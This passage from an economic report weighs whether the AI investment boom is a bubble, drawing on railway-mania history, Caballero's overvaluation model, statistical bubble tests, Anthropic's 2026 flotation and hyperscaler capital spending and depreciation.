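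Established railway companies promoted many new routes themselves to keep newcomers out of their territory. Like the two companies in the previous section, they had to build to protect their existing business.

Others were stealing. George Hudson, the "railway king", was a member of Parliament who controlled four of Britain's largest railway companies. According to Harford, Hudson paid dividends to existing shareholders out of newly raised capital and had companies he controlled buy his own shares at inflated prices. The false dividends made railways look more profitable than they were, which helped raise money for lines that were not worth building.

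### Would Britain have built its railways anyway?

Harford put the case for the mania to Odlyzko and to William Quinn and John Turner, who wrote a history of financial bubbles. All three have studied the mania, and they were less enthusiastic than the defenders of bubbles. Quinn said much of Europe had planned its railways centrally, while funding through a bubble left Britain with "a very inefficiently designed rail network" that still causes problems. If he is right, Britain could have built its railways for less money.

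Odlyzko accepts that the railway network was wasteful but thinks that more government involvement in the 1840s would probably have made it worse, as some eminent railway engineers also believed in the early 1850s. For about a year from mid-1844, a department of the Board of Trade had a larger say in which lines to build, and Casson thinks that keeping this arrangement would have improved the network. But Casson drew his map of a better network with hindsight. In the 1840s, nobody knew how far the technology would improve or how many people would travel, so a ministry would have had to guess too.

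Without the mania, investors might also have built much the same lines more slowly. Although many investors had recently lost money on railways, the network still grew by about 380 miles a year in the 1850s. At that pace, the 4,400 miles added between 1844 and 1850 would have taken until about 1856. Companies would probably have built more slowly than that without the mania, since in the 1850s they were still finishing lines that Parliament had approved during it. Even so, the mania may have brought Britain these lines only several years sooner.

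Having railways several years sooner has some value. Suppose an efficient network costs £100 million and gives society £8 million a year in benefits after running costs, while money can earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere. Building it six years early adds benefits worth about £41 million today. Paying the £100 million now instead of in six years costs an extra £25 million in today's money, so building early is worthwhile. But a network that could have been 25 per cent cheaper costs a third more than it needs to. If haste causes that excess, raising the cost to £133 million, the extra cost of building early is about £59 million, and society would have done better to wait. With these numbers, building early is worthwhile only if haste adds less than about 15 per cent to the cost.

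The mania looks better when compared with a realistic alternative, because slower builders would have made mistakes too. It would also look better if users gained more than £8 million a year, and competing lines did give passengers and shippers more choice. But the losses put people off investing, so by 1860 hardly anyone would buy ordinary railway shares, even though there was wide demand for new lines.

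Britain's railway booms also had different results. Odlyzko told Harford that people who bought railway shares in the 1830s boom eventually did well if they held on. The 1840s mania ended less well, and he called another in the 1860s a disaster for investors, with social gains that may not have outweighed their losses. British railways are therefore good evidence that a technology can be worth far more to a country than to its shareholders, but weaker evidence that Britain needed a mania to get its railways.

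### How a temporary overvaluation could have a permanent effect

A bubble would be easier to defend if it moved the economy to a state it could never reach through sensible investment. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) presents a model in which this can happen with AI.

In most economic models, adding capital lowers its return because the same number of workers have more machines to run. AI capital can do some of the workers' tasks itself, so adding it is partly like adding workers. The return on capital therefore stays flat while companies are deploying AI, and starts to fall again only when they have deployed as much as their data, power supply and organisation allow.

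The model also assumes that the owners of capital save more of their income as they grow richer, and become content with a lower return. AI shifts income towards these owners, so a larger stock of AI capital also makes it cheaper to finance. The economy can come to rest wherever the income from a unit of capital just equals what its owners require:

d(K) = q̄[δ + ρ/(1 + θq̄K)]

Here K is the amount of capital, d(K) is the yearly income per unit of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. q̄ is the price of capital at which new investment exactly replaces what wears out. ρ is the owners' impatience to spend, and θ measures how strongly wealth makes them want to save. The last term is the return the owners require, which falls as their wealth, q̄K, rises.

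For some parameter values, three levels of capital satisfy this equation. The economy can settle at the lowest or the highest. The middle level is a threshold, below which capital falls back towards the low level and above which it grows towards the high one. In the example Caballero charts, the threshold is 11 per cent above the low level. The table compares the economy at the low and high levels.

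| | Low-capital economy | High-capital economy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital (low level = 100) | 100 | 133 |
| Real interest rate | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Wage (low level = 100) | 100 | 103.5 |
| Workers' share of income | 66.7% | 62.3% |

The numbers are hypothetical. Workers earn more in the high-capital economy even though their share of income is smaller, because each has more ordinary capital to work with.

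An economy that starts at the low level of capital will stay there if investors judge everything correctly. The high-capital economy would justify a lot of investment, but only once most of its capital was in place. Suppose investors come to believe, wrongly, that AI capital will return a few percentage points a year more than it really will. The price of existing capital rises above the cost of building more, so companies build. The owners consume less to pay for the investment, and the interest rate rises because so many projects compete for savings.

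The extra return never arrives, and investors slowly lower their estimate of it. If they first expect an extra x₀ a year, then after t years they expect

x₀/(1 + h₀t)

where h₀ is the speed at which they learn. The boom is now a race between building and learning. If capital passes the threshold while enough of the belief remains, the price of capital comes down to what a high-capital economy justifies, and capital keeps growing without any help from optimism. If the belief fades too early, the price crashes and investment falls below what is needed to replace worn-out equipment. Capital then shrinks back to the low level.

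In both of Caballero's illustrative cases, investors begin by expecting an extra 5 percentage points a year. The transition to a high-capital economy succeeds when they take 20 years to halve that estimate and fails when they take one. In the failed case, they correct their mistake before they have built enough. The mistake itself was large enough, since a lasting belief in an extra 0.3 points would have made the high-capital economy reachable from the start.

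All the owners of capital in this model share the same overly optimistic belief about its income, which pushes its price above fundamental value. Nobody buys it to resell to someone more optimistic, so this is an overvaluation and not a bubble in the strict sense.

### What the result depends on

Caballero's argument changed a good deal during 2026. In the May version, *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, a high price could be justified from the start. Investors could all become optimistic together, and the investment that followed would prove them right unless they lost confidence on the way. The June version instead described a price bubble caused by investors mistakenly projecting high returns into the future. The July revision keeps the mistake but derives it from ordinary learning about an uncertain technology. It also includes a proof that correct pricing cannot lift the economy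 from the low level to the high one, so somebody has to overpay for that to happen.

The result depends most on saving behaviour. If θ is zero, so that rich owners want the same return as poorer ones, the economy has only one steady state and a burst of optimism has no permanent effect. The result also requires AI that can replace labour across enough tasks to keep returns flat for a long stretch. Otherwise, diminishing returns set in before owners are rich enough to accept a lower return, and no high-capital steady state exists.

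The model's assumptions about how investors learn favour the boom. Each year, investors set prices as if their current belief will never change, even though they have revised it downwards every year so far. The speed at which they learn also doesn't depend on how much they build. In practice, a company that opens ten data centres finds out sooner whether customers will pay for them than a company that opens one, so a bigger boom might end earlier.

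Workers in the model never earn less than they did before the boom, even if the boom fails. This is partly because the model has no unemployment, banks or debt, so a crash cannot cause a depression like the one after 1873. The model assumes that X, in the formula at the start of this section, is zero.

Faster obsolescence makes the transition harder. When equipment wears out or falls behind more quickly, capital must earn more to be worth holding, which raises the threshold. Caballero showed in the May version that this can eliminate the high-capital economy, and the July formulas imply the same. In the illustrative example, 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. If that rises to 5.1 per cent, the threshold rises from 11 to about 23 per cent above the low level. At 5.2 per cent, the high-capital economy no longer exists. The results are this sensitive because of the particular numbers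 in the example, but faster obsolescence would also make the transition harder with other numbers.

The model's permanent effect also differs from that of railways and dark fibre. A railway cutting or a buried cable remains useful for decades without further investment. In Caballero's high-capital economy, the equipment from the boom wears out, but owners keep finding it worthwhile to replace it. This difference matters for AI because its chips have short lives. The model gives all capital a single rate of wear, so it can't show what happens when the chips become obsolete but the buildings and power lines around them do not.

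### When investors' losses become other people's gains

When a late buyer lost money on a Beanie Baby, only the seller gained. Users gain from investors' losses only if the money pays for something the users want and its owners cannot charge them its full value. Competition usually keeps the price below that value. If one company buys all the bankrupt railways or networks in a region, it can get them cheaply and still charge high prices, so most of what the first investors lost will go to the new owner.

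DeLong expects users to benefit from AI for this reason. He argues that the largest technology firms are spending enormous sums to defend their existing profits, which makes the buildout bigger and leaves less chance for anyone to earn much from AI models. Their shareholders would then be paying for a service that others get cheaply. His forecast, from November 2025, depends on the firms continuing to compete with one another.

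The damage also depends on whose money is lost. Quinn told Harford that a bubble does limited damage when banks stay out of it, as he believes they did in the 1840s. Reuters says the same mania contributed to a banking crisis in 1847. Both can be partly right, because a bad harvest and costly grain imports also strained British banks that year. Shareholders who lose their own savings spend less, and the harm mostly stops there, but a bank that fails also stops lending to shops and farms that had nothing to do with railways.

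The network in the first section was worth $30 million more to society than it cost, although its investors lost money. If nobody would have built it without the excitement, society gained that $30 million from the investors' mistake. But if the investors had borrowed the money from banks, and the defaults had cost other businesses and their workers $40 million, the same network would have left society $10 million worse off.

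## Which tests can tell a bubble from a justified boom while it is still running?

The most direct test for a bubble would compare an asset's price with its correct value, but Fama's joint-hypothesis problem rules that out for nearly every disputed asset. Researchers have instead looked for warning signs that earlier bubbles shared and that investors could have seen at the time. These signs involve prices, the technology, the people buying the shares, or the damage a crash would do.

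So far, most warnings about AI have come too early. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) lists events since late 2022 that investors took as signs that the boom was ending. They include each time Nvidia's market value passed another trillion dollars, and the Chinese model DeepSeek, which made people doubt in early 2025 that AI needed so much spending. Each time, shares later reached new records. Anyone who predicts a crash every year will eventually be right, so a useful test must also give few false alarms and not give its warnings years too early.

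### AI share prices in 2026

The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chipmakers, more than doubled in the first half of 2026 and then lost over a third of its value. These figures are based on closing levels from two market reports, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) and *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026).

| Date | Index | Below the June record |
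|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7,083 | – |
| 22 June 2026 | 14,635 | record |
| End of September | 12,629 | 13.7% |
| 30 October | 10,689 | 27.0% |
| 30 November | 9,439 | 35.5% |
| 4 December | 9,362 | 36.0% |

On 4 December the index was still 32 per cent above its level at the end of 2025, but it would have had to rise 56 per cent to regain its June record.

Nvidia fell 25 per cent in November, while Broadcom, which also makes AI chips, lost less than 1 per cent. In early November the Nasdaq Composite, which covers technology shares more broadly, was about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web. It ended 4 December at nearly the same level as in early November.

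Investors' enthusiasm also moved from one asset to another, which a broad share index can hide. Fortune (2026) reported a strategist's account of several smaller booms and busts. Software shares rose because AI might make their products more useful, then fell because AI agents might replace those products. Silver nearly tripled in price because data centres need good conductors, then fell when investors reconsidered how easily other metals could replace it.

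### Industries that double in two years

Greenwood and colleagues searched American records back to 1926 for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a good five-year return, to leave out industries that were merely recovering from a slump. They found 40 such run-ups. In 21 of them, prices fell by 40 per cent or more from some point in the next two years, which they counted as a crash. Across all industries and dates, the chance of a crash in any two-year period was 14 per cent.

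Yet the average industry neither gained nor lost over the two years after its run-up, and it did no worse than the rest of the market. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42 per cent on average, but the other 19 gained an average of 46 per cent, which nearly offset those losses.

A crash becomes more likely as the rise gets larger. Greenwood and colleagues repeated the analysis with other thresholds and with industries in other countries from 1987 to 2012.

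| Minimum two-year rise, both outright and relative to the market | American run-ups | Crashed | Foreign run-ups | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

A correct warning can be hard to use because prices may keep rising for months. Software shares met the conditions in March 1999, rose by another 59 per cent over the next 11 months, and then fell by 60 per cent. An investor who sold at the signal did better in the end but first had to watch others profit for almost a year. In the 21 American crashes, prices rose by a further 30 per cent on average before they peaked. *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*, from the investment newsletter klementoninvesting, draws the same lesson from a newer study of individual American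 shares by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood.

The crash rates also rest on less evidence than the count of 40 episodes suggests, because the 21 crashes fall into only about eight periods. Five of the crashes followed run-ups that the study first observed between March 1999 and August 2000, and four belong to the boom that ended in 1929. When the whole market collapses, several industries crash together, so each of those crashes adds little new information.

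Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, repeated the test on data the original study had not used. They found 52 run-ups in industry records from 1871 to 1938 and 48 in records from 1926 to 2024. On average, prices were again roughly flat afterwards. But after an industry's prices had doubled in a single year, both a crash and a second boom became more likely. They conclude that a boom predicts large moves in either direction. Greenwood and colleagues found large falls more likely than large rises, with only 18 per cent of their 40 industries going on to beat safe investments by another 40 per cent.

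Other information helps to separate the run-ups that crashed from those that did not. Before a crash, share prices tended to rise abruptly and become more volatile, more companies issued new shares, and newer companies rose faster than older ones. Heavy trading did not help to separate the groups because it occurred in both. Sales growth did not help in the American data either, although it is the study's closest evidence that customers wanted what the industry sold.

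Chip shares almost certainly met the study's main conditions in 2026. The study used its own industry groupings and a two-year window, but those differences are unlikely to matter when a chip index rose by 107 per cent in under six months. The rise was also abrupt. StockCharts' *Is This an AI Bubble?* listed five chip companies whose shares had gained between about 90 and 250 per cent in the three months after a low in March. Between about half and four fifths of comparable American run-ups had ended in a crash, depending on how far chips had outrun the market.

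By 4 December the index was 36 per cent below its record, just short of the study's definition of a crash. Another one-day fall like that day's 6.4 per cent would take it below the threshold of about 8,781. Timing a sale was as hard as in 1999. An investor who sold when the index first closed above 10,000, on 23 April, missed a further rise of 45 per cent in two months, and by December was only about 8 per cent better off than one who had held on.

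Crossing the line would still not show that chip shares had been overpriced in June. Investors may have had good reasons to be optimistic and then received bad news, as in Pástor and Veronesi's learning model. The test also leaves out profits, which can rise along with prices. According to CEIBS's *AI Bubble*, the S&P 500 index of large American companies traded in mid-October at 19.0 times the earnings expected over the next year, far below the level of a mania. But that figure covers hundreds of companies outside AI, and AI companies' expected earnings already assume that AI spending will continue.

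### Prices that grow faster the higher they get

A different kind of test looks at the shape of the rise. Suppose each day's price is yesterday's price multiplied by a number δ, plus a random shock:

xₜ = δxₜ₋₁ + shock

If δ is exactly 1, yesterday's price is the best guess for today's. Statisticians call this a unit root, and share prices usually behave roughly this way. If δ is 1.01, a share is expected to rise by $1 tomorrow when it costs $100 and by $2 when it costs $200. Such a price is called explosive, because each rise makes the next one larger. Most unit-root tests check whether δ is below 1, but a right-tailed test checks whether it is too far above 1 to be easily explained by chance.

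The idea of testing for explosive prices comes from the theory of rational bubbles, in which the bubble part of a price must grow every year at the rate of return investors require. A large enough bubble would therefore make the whole price explosive.

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, applied such a test to 12 large technology and chip companies. They estimated δ from an initial stretch of daily prices, then re-estimated it as they added each day. Each time, they subtracted 1 from δ and multiplied the result by the number of days included. By their rule, a bubble begins when this figure stays above a threshold for two months and ends when it stays below a separate threshold for one month. To set the threshold for a bubble's start, they simulated thousands of price series without bubbles and chose a level that about 90 per cent of them stayed below.

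The new method's main improvement is that it allows for changes in volatility. The standard method assumes that random shocks stay about the same size, so it can misclassify a turbulent period as a bubble. Between 2022 and 2026, the standard method found explosive prices in 11 of the 12 companies, while the new method found them in six. Between 2018 and 2020, the standard method found them in 10 of the 11 companies it could test, and the new method found them only in Tesla. In simulations that contained a bubble, the new method detected it 64 to 98 per cent of the time, always more often than the standard method did.

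The results for AI are mixed:

- Nvidia had a bubble from November 2023 to September 2024, or from January to August 2024 according to the paper's charts.
- The Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC entered one in September 2025, and Alphabet and the memory-chip maker Micron did so in October. All three were continuing when the data ended in 2026.
- Broadcom and the software company Palantir had shorter episodes.
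- Microsoft, Apple and Amazon had no lasting episode, and neither did the Nasdaq index as a whole.

The evidence is strongest for Micron, the only company whose likely range of δ over the whole period lay entirely above 1. One or two false alarms among the others would not be surprising. If a tenth of series without bubbles cross the threshold, about one of 12 companies should cross it by chance, although the two-month rule should remove some of these false alarms.

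A bigger problem is that profits can also grow explosively. With 500 days of prices, the threshold is a δ of about 1.0012. A share that climbed smoothly by 40 per cent a year would exceed it, even if the company's profits had grown just as fast and investors had never thought of reselling. As Wang and Chen put it, such tests can detect explosive prices but cannot prove those prices irrational.

The bubble that Sarkar and Wells identify in Nvidia's shares began around an unexpectedly good earnings report and ended after a report that led to smaller upward revisions, which they see as support for their dates. But the same pattern would appear if investors were sensibly raising their estimates of Nvidia's value. The shares also did not crash when the supposed bubble ended. They reached $147 in November 2024, two months after the end date, and were worth $152.55 on 30 November 2026, even after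 their worst month in more than four years.

The test has a better record on the dot-com boom, but it signalled a bubble very early. Sarkar and Wells date the start of the Nasdaq bubble to April 1995, almost five years before the peak. The index closed at 1,005 in August 1995, 5,132 at the peak in March 2000 and 1,185 near the bottom in September 2002, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019). Even after losing 77 per cent, the Nasdaq was higher than it had been four months after the signal. Either prices in 1995 were not yet too high, or the crash did not fully correct them.

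Betting against Micron when its explosive period began would have been ruinous. According to StockCharts, its shares more than tripled in the three months after their March 2026 low.

### Scoring a technology on its circumstances

Most histories of bubbles examine only technologies that had one, so they can't show whether technologies without bubbles shared the same conditions. To avoid this problem, Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland studied 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, including some that never had a bubble, such as polyester and the laser. (Their book has the same title as Abreu and Brunnermeier's paper.) Goldfarb and Kirsch found that four conditions made a bubble more likely.

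The most important factor is uncertainty about who will profit from the technology and how. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the money in radio would come from broadcasting, making receivers or making transmitters, so investors could tell a hopeful story about each. With the telephone, by contrast, rival inventors had little to offer investors once the US Supreme Court had upheld Alexander Graham Bell's patents.

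A bubble also needs what Goldfarb and Kirsch call pure plays, companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the new technology. If only large, diversified firms develop an invention, investors have no way to bet on it. The remaining conditions are a story persuasive enough to align many people's hopes, and novice investors who believe it. Novices are most likely to buy when they can see for themselves that the product works. In the late 1990s anyone could order from the online toy shop eToys and feel they understood the company. In February 2000 it was worth $7.7 billion, a third more than Toys "R" Us, whose sales in one day matched eToys' sales for all of 1999.

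Electric lighting in Cleveland and London comes close to a controlled comparison. The inventor Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with arc lamps in 1879, and wealthy local businessmen financed his company. Its shares hardly traded, and no bubble followed. In London, ordinary investors could easily buy shares in companies using the same system, and they had up to two weeks to pay. British electrical companies attracted about £7 million in the first five months of 1882. That May, the main Brush company there lost £600,000 of its market value in three days. Because the technology was the same in both cities, access to the shares probably explains much of the difference.

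Goldfarb and Kirsch then tried their framework on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and keyhole surgery. In 2025 Goldfarb applied it to AI for Wired magazine and scored AI 8 on a scale of 0 to 8. AI met all four conditions, and its closest historical matches included aviation and broadcast radio, whose bubbles both ended in the crash of 1929.

This is a serious warning, but part of the pattern comes from how Goldfarb and Kirsch define a bubble. They count a boom and bust as a bubble only if many novices were buying and people were telling identifiable stories about the technology. Novices and stories are also two of their four causes, so some of the link between causes and bubbles is true by definition. The comparison between Cleveland and London does not depend on that definition.

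The score also doesn't include prices. AI could score 8 whether Nvidia traded at $18 a share, its price in January 2023, or at ten times that. Someone who read the Wired article and sold chip shares at the end of 2025 would have missed the doubling that followed, and in December 2026 would still have been worse off for selling. Goldfarb and Kirsch say their conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient, so a high score means only that a bubble is likely at some stage.

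How much the score adds depends on how common bubbles are. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* cites a 2018 study of 51 innovations that found bubbles accompanied 37 of them. Someone who predicted a bubble for all 51 would have been right 73 per cent of the time without using the score.

### Ranking booms by the damage they could do

The Economist compared AI with ten historical bubbles on what set them off, how much capital went into them, how long the assets lasted and who stood to lose. AI ranked behind only the three largest railway busts of the nineteenth century, by what The Economist calls a "rough-and-ready" reckoning.

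These criteria rank booms by the harm they do. A boom that politicians start, for instance by changing taxes or regulations, tends to do more damage than one that an invention starts, because it moves investors as a herd. Booms also rank as more harmful if they cause bank losses or fund short-lived assets.

The Economist ranked AI highly partly because of spending that had not yet happened. American AI firms had by then invested the equivalent of 3 to 4 per cent of a year's national income over four years, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for British railways in the 1840s, but forecasters expected $2.9 trillion of data-centre construction worldwide between 2025 and 2028. The Economist also estimated that the average American technology firm's assets last nine years, compared with 15 for telecom assets in the 1990s.

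All ten of the earlier episodes had already burst, so the ranking assumes a crash and estimates how bad it would be. It provides no evidence on whether AI shares are overpriced. A factor that makes a crash more damaging can also make a bubble less likely. Short-lived chips worsen the aftermath of a crash because less usable equipment remains, but investors also find it harder to sustain a bubble in the price of equipment that will soon be obsolete.

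### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026, while chip shares were falling. The Associated Press reported that it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, in the largest flotation on record. The shares rose by 17 per cent on their first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Fortune reported in December that they had dropped below $83 within a week but stood about 45 per cent above the offer price by 4 December.

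Neither price test works on a share with such a short history. The run-up test needs two years of returns, and the explosive-price test needs a long stretch of ordinary prices for comparison. A first-day gain of 17 per cent is also modest compared with eBay's 163 per cent in 1998.

In one of the later swings, Anthropic's market value rose by at least $670 billion in two weeks or less, between its low and 4 December. News about the company's future income could justify such a large, fast rise, though it is hard to think what that news would be. A small change in expected growth can have a large effect on value. The share in the first section doubled in value when its expected growth rose by two percentage points.

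Disagreement among investors is another possible explanation. Only about 5 per cent of the company's shares were on sale, so a fairly small group of optimists could set the price for the whole company. If a lockup is keeping insiders from selling, its end will be a better test than the first two weeks were, as it was for internet shares in 2000.

The flotation also gave ordinary investors a very large pure play in AI models, which by Goldfarb and Kirsch's reasoning makes a bubble easier to form. But it is little help in predicting when a bubble will peak. The browser company Netscape offered a similar bet on the internet when it floated in August 1995, more than four years before the market peaked.

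Wang and Chen address such difficulties by combining several kinds of evidence. They start with "residual exuberance", the gap between the logarithm of an asset's price and the logarithm of its estimated fundamental value. If a share trades at $200, the gap is about 0.69 for an analyst who values it at $100 and zero for one who values it at $200. They would take the possibility of a bubble more seriously if this gap kept growing while prices were explosive, investors were unusually excited and sales were weak.

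On that basis they concluded in May 2026 that AI had localized bubbles around a real technology. They were most worried about private developers of AI models (which then included Anthropic), application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. Their approach is sensible, but the pieces of evidence overlap, because a single steep rise in chip shares will trigger both the run-up test and the explosive-price test and also create a good deal of public excitement.

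### The same tests on a plush toy

None of these tests measures how useful a technology is. Beanie Babies, which are toys, would trigger some of the same warnings as Nvidia, whose chips run much of the world's AI. A very useful technology can also show no sign of a bubble on any of the tests if its shares are cheap or if nobody can buy them.

The price of Stripes the tiger rose from $5 in shops to about $250, well above any threshold for a run-up. An index of all Beanie Babies would have risen much less, because shops were still selling new designs for $5. The crash rates come from shares in industries with sales and profits, so they do not give the odds that a toy's price will crash.

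The explosive-price test would need a long, regular record of what the same toy sold for, but collectors had price guides instead, which gave estimates. If a guide raised its estimate for a bear by 5 per cent every month, the series would count as explosive even if nobody had bought the bear.

Goldfarb and Kirsch designed their scoring for technologies, but most of it also applies to Beanie Babies. Nobody knew which designs would stay scarce, most buyers had never speculated before, and the story about retired toys was simple and persuasive. The pure-play condition fits less well because Ty Warner owned the whole company, so outsiders could not buy shares. But they could buy the toys, which were a purer bet on the craze than shares would have been.

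By The Economist's criteria, Beanie Babies would probably rank below all ten of its historical bubbles. The craze absorbed little capital, banks had almost nothing at stake, and most collectors lost amounts they could afford.

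## How much AI infrastructure is being built, and how long will it last?

Whether companies are overbuilding depends on how much AI equipment they install and how long it stays worth running. Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) do most of the spending on AI infrastructure, and by late October 2026 their spending plans for the year totalled roughly $800 billion. Well over half the cost of an AI data centre goes on chips and other computing equipment, which may be worth running for only three to six years.

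### Capital expenditure from 2022 to 2026

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the five companies' capital expenditure from their filings and, for 2026, from the forecasts available in June. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives newer guidance from third-quarter results for all of them except Oracle.

| $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, as of June | 2026, as of October |
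|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 65 (June figure) |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 785–805 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | – | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | about 2.5% |

The last jump looks a little steeper than it was because the Microsoft and Oracle figures up to 2025 cover financial years that ended in May or June, while the 2026 figures roughly follow the calendar year. For those two companies, the last jump therefore spans 18 months instead of 12.

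The October totals look achievable. The four largest spenders spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and over $515 billion in the first nine months. To reach the totals, they need to spend another $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter, about as much as in the third. Only Microsoft lowered its forecast. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed its lower-than-expected spending on late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers and said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five companies will spend $1.09 trillion that year, though none of the companies had given formal guidance.

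Wachter and Wachter estimate that telecom investment peaked at about 1.5 per cent of American GDP, so the AI buildout has passed it by a wide margin. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) gives yearly averages over whole booms: 0.8 per cent for telecom from 1996 to 2003, 1.1 per cent for electrification from 1905 to 1925, and 2.4 per cent for American railways from 1865 to 1890. AI spending in 2026 is about level with the railway average, but railway investment averaged that much over 25 years.

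These percentages are worldwide spending as a share of American GDP, and the spending includes things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and satellites. The five companies were already spending $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. Subtracting that from the October total leaves about $640 billion, or 2 per cent of GDP, which is still above the telecom peak.

The table also omits some AI spending. Wachter and Wachter expect neoclouds and Elon Musk's xAI to add about $95 billion in 2026. Including the neoclouds doesn't double-count spending, because a hyperscaler that rents chips from a neocloud records the rent as a running cost. Oracle's figure omits chips that its customers buy and install in its data centres.

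In March 2026 Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that American data centres had about 50 gigawatts of capacity, with another 36 under construction. The data centres under construction would, by his estimate, use as much electricity as 27 to 36 million American homes. Announced plans could add as much as 200 gigawatts between 2026 and 2032, though developers may never build some of the planned capacity.

### The parts of a data centre

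An ordinary rack, a cabinet of servers, draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, and moving air can cool it. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts. Air can't carry away that much heat, so operators increasingly pipe liquid to the chips. An AI data centre therefore needs different cooling and wiring from an older one.

Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus at about $8.2 billion. The lifespans in this table come from the newsletter ARPU.

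| Part | Cost | Share | Likely life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers, storage and networking | $5.6 billion | 68% | 4–5 years |
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | $2.2 billion | 27% | 20 years for the shell, 10–15 for cooling, wiring and generators |
| Substations, transmission and grid connection | $0.4 billion | 5% | 20 years for the connection |

Alphabet's spending splits similarly. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent of its investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35 per cent went on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb puts the physical and electrical infrastructure at 30 to 50 per cent of a data centre's cost.

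### What a year of building costs

A company spreads the cost of a data centre over the years it expects to use the equipment, instead of deducting it all from profit in the year it pays. The amount it deducts each year is called depreciation. Under the usual straight-line method, which deducts the same amount every year, a $40,000 chip with a five-year life reduces profit by $8,000 a year.

This example assumes that 60 per cent of the $755 billion that Wachter and Wachter list for 2026 goes on chips and 40 per cent on structures that last 20 years. The structures cost $302 billion, or about $15 billion a year. The chips cost $453 billion, and their yearly cost depends heavily on how long they last. Covering depreciation only recovers the original outlay, so the last column shows the constant yearly income, after running costs, that would also give investors a return of 8 per cent.

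| Life of chips | Chips ($ billions a year) | Structures | Total depreciation | Income needed for an 8% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 76 | 15 | 91 | 129 |
| 5 years | 91 | 15 | 106 | 144 |
| 3 years | 151 | 15 | 166 | 207 |

The yearly cost rises by $60 billion if chips last three years instead of five, but by only $15 billion if the structures last 10 years instead of 20.

The research group Epoch AI's model of a single large site is similarly sensitive to how long the equipment lasts. A data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run in the model's main case, $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years, and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Electricity costs only about $0.6 billion a year on the same inputs, so the life of the equipment matters far more than the price of power.

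The table covers only one year's purchases. If the five companies spent $755 billion every year, their yearly depreciation would climb to about $529 billion by the fifth year. By then, the total would be the same whether chips lasted three years or five, because either way the yearly depreciation on chips would equal one year's chip purchases. The assumed life therefore affects reported profits most while spending is growing fast, as it is now. But even with steady spending, if chips lasted three years, the companies would have only three years' worth in use instead of five.

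### The dispute over accounting lives

Each company makes its own estimate of how long its servers will last. The four largest spenders all lengthened their estimates between 2020 and 2025, and Amazon later undid part of its increase.

| Company | Change in assumed server life | Effect the company reported |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4 to 6 years, from July 2022 | $3.7 billion more operating income in the first year |
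| Alphabet | 4 to 6 years, from January 2023 | $3.9 billion less depreciation in 2023 |
| Meta | 4 to 5.5 years in three steps, the last in 2025 | $2.9 billion less depreciation in 2025, from the last step |
| Amazon | 3 to 6 years in three steps by 2024, then back to 5 for some equipment in 2025 | $217 million more depreciation a quarter, from the reversal |

Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, argues that these useful lives are too long. In late 2025 he called understating depreciation in this way "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the industry would understate it by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Others who share his view expect each new generation of chips to make the last one obsolete. Amazon's decision to shorten the useful lives of its servers gives this view some support, since the company cited the faster pace of technology,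 particularly in AI. Meta lengthened the useful lives of its servers in the same reporting season.

Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, replies that two companies can honestly assign different lives to the same machine, because an accounting life is how long the owner plans to keep it. A company that plans to sell a $40,000 chip for $16,000 after three years should record $8,000 a year in depreciation, the same as one that keeps the chip for five years until it is worthless. A company that assumes too long a life also has to record the missing expense later. Amazon took a charge of about $920 million when it decided to retire some equipment early.

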